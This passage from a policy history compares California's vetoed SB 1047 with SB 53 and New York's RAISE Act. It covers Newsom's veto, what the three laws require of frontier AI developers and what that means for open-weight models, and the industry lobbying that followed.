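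Newsom's choice of advisers gave some support to the view that opponents had won him over. On the day of the veto he announced that Li would help develop new safeguards, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Zvi took Li's appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz "did get to Newsom in the end". However, Li did not need the firm's help to reach Newsom, because her Stanford institute had been part of a partnership that followed his 2023 executive order on AI. The governor's office described the new work as building on that partnership.

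Newsom had strong reasons to veto the bill apart from any argument about open source. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the state had announced a partnership with NVIDIA the month before. Pelosi, one of the most powerful Democrats in his state, opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Google and the trade associations of the largest companies.

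Wiener was willing to amend the bill and told Goldman in July that he "would love for the governor to provide feedback". If open weights had been Newsom's main concern, he could have asked for an exemption, but there is no public sign that he did. The effect on open developers was probably one of several things that worried him, and he would probably have vetoed the bill over the others alone.

### SB 53, the milder successor

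In their June 2025 report, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, and that the law provide for incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, one of the report's lead writers, had also helped lead the 2024 paper on the marginal risk of open models.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the report's recommendations. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it to be closer to SB 53. They did so in 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

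| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
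| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes, for models the developer controls | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
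| Exemption for open weights | No | No | No |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, but SB 53 does the same. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test limits the main duties to even fewer developers. Those duties are much lighter, which suggests that Newsom had objected more to the strictness of SB 1047 than to its scope. The experts' report may also have changed his mind.

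*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a press interview, similarly suggests that SB 53 was more popular because it was less severe, with an emphasis on transparency instead of liability. The change in fines gives an idea of the difference. For a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to

10% × $1 billion = $100 million

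which is a hundred times the maximum for one violation under SB 53.

### What lasted for open developers

Two open-source objections had a lasting effect on these laws, which contain neither the shutdown requirement nor the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. That ban could have kept a developer from publishing weights. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 included a similar ban, but later amendments removed it.

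These changes also benefited closed developers, so open-source advocates cannot claim them as theirs alone. OpenAI and Google had as much reason as Meta to dislike a rule that let a court decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

SB 53 also suits open models better in two smaller ways. First, large developers must explain how they protect "unreleased" model weights, so the duty ends when a company publishes them. Biden's 2023 order did not distinguish between released and unreleased weights. Second, a company counts as a developer only if it has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations itself. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore has no duties as a developer, however much computing power the original developer used. This rule is simpler and more lenient than the fine-tuning thresholds that Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz argued over in 2024.

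Other objections failed, as neither state exempts open-weight models and both laws apply based on a model's size rather than its use. A company such as Meta would have the same duties for an open model above the threshold as OpenAI has for a closed one. But it could meet them without keeping the weights private, because the main duties are to publish a safety plan, report on each new model before release and tell the state about serious incidents.

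SB 53 brought back much of SB 1047, including the published safety plans, incident reports, protection for employees who report dangers, and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster like those LAION had asked the EU for in 2023.

Illinois legislators passed their own bill, SB 315, in 2026. With three states acting, opponents could no longer describe California as an outlier, and they put more effort into arguing that states should not regulate frontier models at all.

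### How the 2023 campaigners responded

Andreessen Horowitz had told Wiener in 2024 that SB 1047 would violate the Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that the firm suggested in a 2025 blog post that some Californian bills might do the same. OpenAI, which had been on the opposite side from Andreessen Horowitz in 2023, wrote to Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards. Neither objection has much to do with open weights, and a closed developer could make both. Meta was more favourable to SB 53, which it described as a step towards regulation that balanced safety and innovation.

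Andreessen Horowitz also began spending much more on elections. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want a single national policy on AI and opposes those who favour stricter state laws. That November the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.
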